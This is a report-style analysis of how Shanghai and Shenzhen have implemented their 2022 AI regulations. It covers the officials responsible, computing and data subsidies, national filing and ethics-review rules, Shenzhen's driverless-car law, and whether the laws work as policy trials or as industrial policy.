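Wu Jincheng held the post in July 2019, when the security committee began, and in February 2022, when the AI bill was on the city's agenda. Wu probably still held it when the law passed in September, but none of the sources found confirm this.

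Zhang Ying, the next director, was the commission's chief engineer in April 2019, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI alliance formed as city readies for future* (2019), and its vice chair by February 2022. By July 2025 Zhang was both director and a deputy secretary-general of the city government, a senior post that involves coordinating departments. By April 2026 Tang Wenkan was director, and Zhang remained deputy secretary-general. Outlook Weekly quotes both of them on AI policy, so Zhang still had a public role in it after leaving the commission. Tang is the most recent director found.

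Below the director, the commission has a department for AI development, which took part in the February 2022 meeting. *Shanghai forms alliance for AI advantage* (He, 2019) identifies Zhang Hongtao as the official in charge of the commission's AI unit in May 2019. No later name was found, and someone else may well hold the job now.

Above the commission, a vice mayor speaks for the city on AI. Zhang Wei did so at the 2022 meeting, and Chen Jie (陈杰) did so on 7 July 2026, briefing reporters on the AI industry and that year's World AI Conference (唐, 2026, *超300款产品全球首发！2026世界人工智能大会即将在上海举行*). The strategy committee's vice chairman in 2022 was also called Chen Jie, but it is unclear from the two reports whether this is the same person.

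Shenzhen's officials are harder to identify. No source found for this report names the head of the industry bureau or of any separate AI office in the city. Lin Yi, a deputy director of the bureau, discussed the city's AI plans on a television programme in July 2024, according to Shenzhen Daily. Lin talked about software, data and smart driving, and the newspaper reported no remarks from Lin on ethics or supervision.

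## How the regulations have been carried out since 2022

Shanghai and Shenzhen have both spent heavily on AI since 2022, much as their laws called for. There is far less evidence that either city has acted on the articles in its law that deal with AI risk. The main checks that AI companies in the two cities now face are filing and ethics review, both of which come from national rules.

### What the cities paid for

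Shanghai gives companies vouchers towards the cost of computing power for training and running AI. The vouchers are worth 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) a year, according to the Outlook Weekly article that Fudan University published in English. Companies get access without applying and can pay for the computing power after using it. The city has also set up a fund of about 10 billion yuan that invests in other AI funds.

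The output of Shanghai's larger AI companies reached 637 billion yuan in 2025, more than twice the 2021 figure. AI grew quickly almost everywhere in those years, so the increase does not show how much the law contributed. Outlook Weekly mentions the law as one of several earlier steps behind the city's 2025 policies, but does not present it as the basis for the vouchers.

On 18 December 2024, the Shenzhen Industry and Information Technology Bureau set out the city's subsidies in *深圳市打造人工智能先锋城市的若干措施*, a list of 18 support measures. Six of the measures have a yearly ceiling.

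| What the city subsidises | Yearly ceiling | Most that one recipient or project can get |
|---|---|---|
| Renting computing power to train large models | 500 million yuan | 10 million yuan, up to 50% of the contract (60% for start-ups) |
| Buying or sharing training data | 50 million yuan | 2 million yuan for buyers, 1 million for those who share |
| Using generative AI models filed with the national internet regulator | 100 million yuan | 2 million yuan, up to 30% of the cost |
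| AI projects in manufacturing, services and science | 100 million yuan | 2 million yuan, or 10 million for leading projects |
| AI products for government and public services | 50 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
| Basic research and key technologies | 300 million yuan | 30 million yuan |

The ceilings add up to 1.1 billion yuan a year, though actual spending may have been lower. The measures last two years, so they are due to expire in mid-December 2026.

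The subsidy for using generative AI models also encourages compliance, because a company that builds on an unfiled model cannot claim it. But the filing requirement is national. The preamble of the subsidy document cites the national AI strategy and a 2023 policy from Guangdong province, and does not mention Shenzhen's own AI law.

The same document promised a 10-billion-yuan pool of AI investment. In February 2025, city officials announced an industry fund of that size for AI and robotics and another 4.5 billion yuan in funding for that year (Xinhua, *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund*, 2025).

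Shenzhen's action plan for 2025–2026 followed in March. Its targets were for the AI industry to grow by more than 20% a year, for the city to have over ten "unicorns" (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion), and for at least 100 new uses of AI to be opened in public services each year. The text, which Laoyaoba reprinted, does not mention the 2022 law. Its only line on governance, at the end of an item about trade fairs and competitions, is an instruction to departments to guide companies through filing and make them more aware of compliance. A separate plan for AI devices such as phones and glasses, Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Accelerating the Development of Artificial Intelligence Terminal Industry* (2025), opens by citing other industrial plans as its basis.

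Officials may have relied on the 2022 laws without citing them. But Shanghai already had a five-year plan for AI, and Shenzhen had its reform mandate from Beijing, so both cities would probably have funded the industry even without the laws.

### The missing rules and lists

Two Chinese-language web searches, one for each city, found no implementing measures for the risk tiers and none of Shanghai's three possible lists, which would cover high-risk products, forbidden activities and minor offences that go unpunished. They also found no published assessment of an AI product under either law, no penalty under either law, and no report by Shanghai's legislature on how its law was working. The searches did not cover court databases, so they are weak evidence of whether a judge has ever cited either law.

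The lack of reported penalties is also weak evidence that the laws are not being enforced. An official who fined an AI company would have to cite a national statute, so the decision might never mention the city's law. The lack of published assessments is weak evidence too, because neither law requires companies to publish them.

The missing lists are harder to justify, because companies cannot comply with a high-risk list they have never seen or be reassured by an unpublished negative list. Chinese city departments do publish lists of this sort. For example, the issue of Shenzhen's official gazette that contained the AI subsidies also included a finance bureau list of accounting and government procurement offences that would bring a lighter penalty or none. The list sets conditions for each offence, such as that an accounting firm's breach was minor, caused no harm and was promptly corrected.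 Shanghai's departments could write something similar for AI companies.

In its report on 2025, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission lists five new AI policies under a heading about improving the "governance system" (治理体系). They cover cloud computing, open-source software, robots, AI in manufacturing and wider use of AI. All five titles are about developing or using the technology, which is a further hint of the city's priorities.

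Officials may apply the tiers through internal guidance. If so, a company would learn its product's risk level only by asking or when an official contacted it.

### Filing with the internet regulator

Since 15 August 2023, the national Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have also required developers to file chatbots, image generators and similar services open to the public with regulators.

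*AI Safety in China* (2025), by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, compares the filing process to licensing. By its account, a developer must carry out a safety assessment that includes testing the model against a bank of questions, and must give regulators access before launch so that they can check its performance. The provincial and national internet regulators must then both approve the model. The tests look for political content that the state forbids, discrimination and commercial violations, among other things.

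By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process nationwide. Shanghai's share grew quickly:

- 60 large models in total in the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's report on 2024
- 137 in its report on 2025
- 157 generative AI services by 3 April 2026, according to Outlook Weekly

No comparable count was found for Shenzhen. Shanghai's own internet regulator gives the first approval to companies there, but Shenzhen companies get theirs from Guangdong's provincial regulator.

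Filing applies to only part of what the 2022 laws cover. A hiring tool that a company uses internally probably would not need to be filed, because it is not a service offered to the public. Unlike the cities' tiers, though, filing requires a company to complete a procedure before it launches a public chatbot, and it allows a regulator to refuse.

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, began a campaign against unfiled models, weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated content and other abuses. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a partly AI-written newsletter from the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree. Local offices carried out the campaign, and the Shanghai office set requirements for different types of platform. The newsletter does not break the total down by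 city or mention the 2022 laws.

### Ethics review becomes a national duty

The national rules on AI ethics review are closer to what the two cities intended. The industry ministry and nine other bodies adopted them on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), and announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial translation.

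The rules cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health or the environment. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do such work must set up their own ethics committees. A project leader applies to the committee with a description of the algorithm, the data sources, the likely users, an assessment of the risks and a plan for handling them. An organisation without a suitable committee must use an outside review centre.

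The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It considers fairness, privacy and whether users can control the system, among other things. It checks approved projects again, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or stop them.

Three kinds of development also need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
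- algorithms and apps that can sway public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk

This is a short national list of high-risk AI work, and neither city has published its own. The list applies to development, whereas Shanghai's tiers were meant to cover products and services on the market.

Many chatbots may not need the second review. Under Article 26, it may be unnecessary if a project is already subject to filing or another approval that takes ethics into account. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. Geopolitechs' commentary claims that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but the articles it translates contain no such requirement.

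Local authorities organise the expert reviews, except for companies and institutions that answer directly to the central government. They also supervise the system in their area and may write more detailed rules. Article 33 of the national rules defines "local" authorities as departments chosen by provincial governments. Shanghai ranks as a province, so it can choose its own, while Guangdong chooses for Shenzhen. Shenzhen therefore has the smaller formal role under the national rules, although its 2022 law demands more on ethics than Shanghai's. Shenzhen's 2024 plan for science ethics still gives the city's departments work, but they would do it under the province.

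For penalties, the measures rely on other national laws.

A trial of the new ethics review system began in May 2026 in provincial-level regions that have a national pilot zone for AI industry and applications. The tasks include writing provincial review rules and exploring review centres, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The report does not name the regions, but Shanghai has such a zone in Pudong, and Shenzhen's 2024 subsidy document refers to building one there. Both cities may therefore get working ethics review through the national trial before they get it through their own laws.

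### Shenzhen's firmer rules for self-driving cars

Shenzhen's legislature can write strict rules for AI when it wants to. On 23 June 2022, two months before it passed the AI law, the standing committee passed a regulation on intelligent connected vehicles, which covers self-driving cars. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress amended the regulation on 25 May 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 July.

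A company that wants to sell a new driverless taxi in Shenzhen must first get the model into the national vehicle catalogue or the city's own. For the city catalogue, the industry bureau reviews the application, and an approved laboratory then tests the vehicle against a local standard. The bureau can limit where and how the vehicle is used. The police must register each car, and the transport department must license both the operator and the car before the car carries paying passengers. Each car must send safety data to a government platform. It must also record at least the 90 seconds before a crash or fault, including video, and keep the recording for at least 30 days.

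The law also says that when a crash is the car's fault, the driver pays if the system still needs a human ready to take over, and the owner or manager pays if the car was driving itself at a higher level of automation. Whoever paid can then seek repayment from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash.

The penalties are also specific, and the AI law has none comparable. Testing a car on the road without permission can bring a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the police seize the car. A company that sells an unlisted model loses the vehicles and pays a fine of three to five times their value.

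Both laws involve the same bureau. Under the vehicle law it has a procedure to follow and can reject a product, while under the AI law it is in charge of an industry whose risk levels nobody has defined. Shenzhen used its special economic zone powers for both laws, so a lack of legal authority does not explain the difference.

The difference in how the regulations have been carried out is probably due to their subjects. Cars already had catalogues, number plates, insurance and traffic police, and the legislature could adapt all of these to automated driving. The term "AI" covers everything from a translation app to a hospital system, and these systems have no equivalent of a number plate. A crash is also easier to recognise than an unfair ranking of job applicants.

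The vehicle law also promotes the industry it regulates. The 2026 amendment lets the city explore opening all its roads to testing and running commercial trials, and it supports testing similar vehicles in batches. It is unclear how often the city has imposed the fines.

### Local trials or industrial policy?

In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI argues that local AI policies may hint at future national ones, because China has long tried out policies locally and adopted the successful ones nationally. Ng also reports that a senior official of the national legislature seemed to prefer local trials and flexible use of existing rules to an immediate national AI law. But Ng is discussing local policies on large models and artificial general intelligence, describes them as aimed mainly at development, and does not name the two 2022 laws.

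*Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar path from local experiments to national standards in self-driving cars and financial AI. These cases support the view that local rules serve as trials for national ones in single sectors, where a city can test a particular product under specific rules. They are less useful for judging a general AI law that does not define its tiers.

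The cities' political mandates also fit the view that the regulations are trials. Shenzhen's drafters said they wanted to test legislation for the country, and during a visit in April 2025 Xi Jinping urged Shanghai to set an example for other regions in AI development and governance. Yet Shenzhen dropped one proposal that would have been a real experiment. The South China Morning Post reported in 2022 that the draft had included a fast-track review for testing medical AI products, while the final law only encourages hospitals to adopt AI.

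The regulations can also be read as industrial policies with some ethics language attached. Pangyue Cheng and Ernest Lim, legal scholars in Hong Kong and Singapore, come closest to this reading. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2025), they argue that local governments steer AI companies with subsidies, tax breaks and grants instead of restrictions. They are writing about local AI policy in general, but Shenzhen's subsidy for using filed models is an example of what they describe. CSET's introduction to the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress law also describes its aims in terms of computing, finance, talent and the use of AI in city government. CSET's note on the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress law gives ethics more weight, as a safeguard against discrimination and invasions of privacy.

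The 2026 national ethics measures show no clear sign of borrowing from the Shanghai and Shenzhen laws, though they might have if those laws were trials for national rules. Their first article cites national laws and policies, and the ministry traces the measures to national documents from 2022 and 2023 and a 2024 party meeting. Their list of high-risk work resembles the high-risk list Shanghai planned, but national rules on science ethics are a likelier model. Geopolitechs notes that those rules already listed activities needing expert review.

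Hangzhou, another technology centre, provides more evidence of influence between cities. It passed a law to promote robots on 29 December 2025, according to China Daily's *China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics passed in Hangzhou* (2025). The draft of that law, *杭州市促进具身智能机器人产业发展条例（草案）*, sets out district governments' duties in almost the same words as Shanghai's 2022 regulation. Both texts also define their industry as its core products plus the related businesses that grow up around them. Hangzhou may have copied Shanghai, or both may have used stock phrases. The matching passages are about running an industry rather than controlling risk.

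Merits & Tree reports that in July 2026 Xiamen and Hangzhou each published a draft law to promote the AI industry. Xiamen's draft has a chapter on safety governance, and Hangzhou's provides for risk assessment and emergency response. Other cities are evidently using the form that Shenzhen and Shanghai chose in 2022, a promotion law with a section on safety, though they may not have copied individual articles.

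The evidence so far fits the industrial-policy reading better. The cities did try out a form of law, and other cities seem to be following it. But to test the risk tiers, a city would have to assign some products to them and record what happened, and neither city has published any sign of doing so. On 31 July 2026, China's national planning agency promised to speed up work on a national AI law. Its drafters can borrow the cities' wording, but there are no public results from either city showing whether the tiers work.
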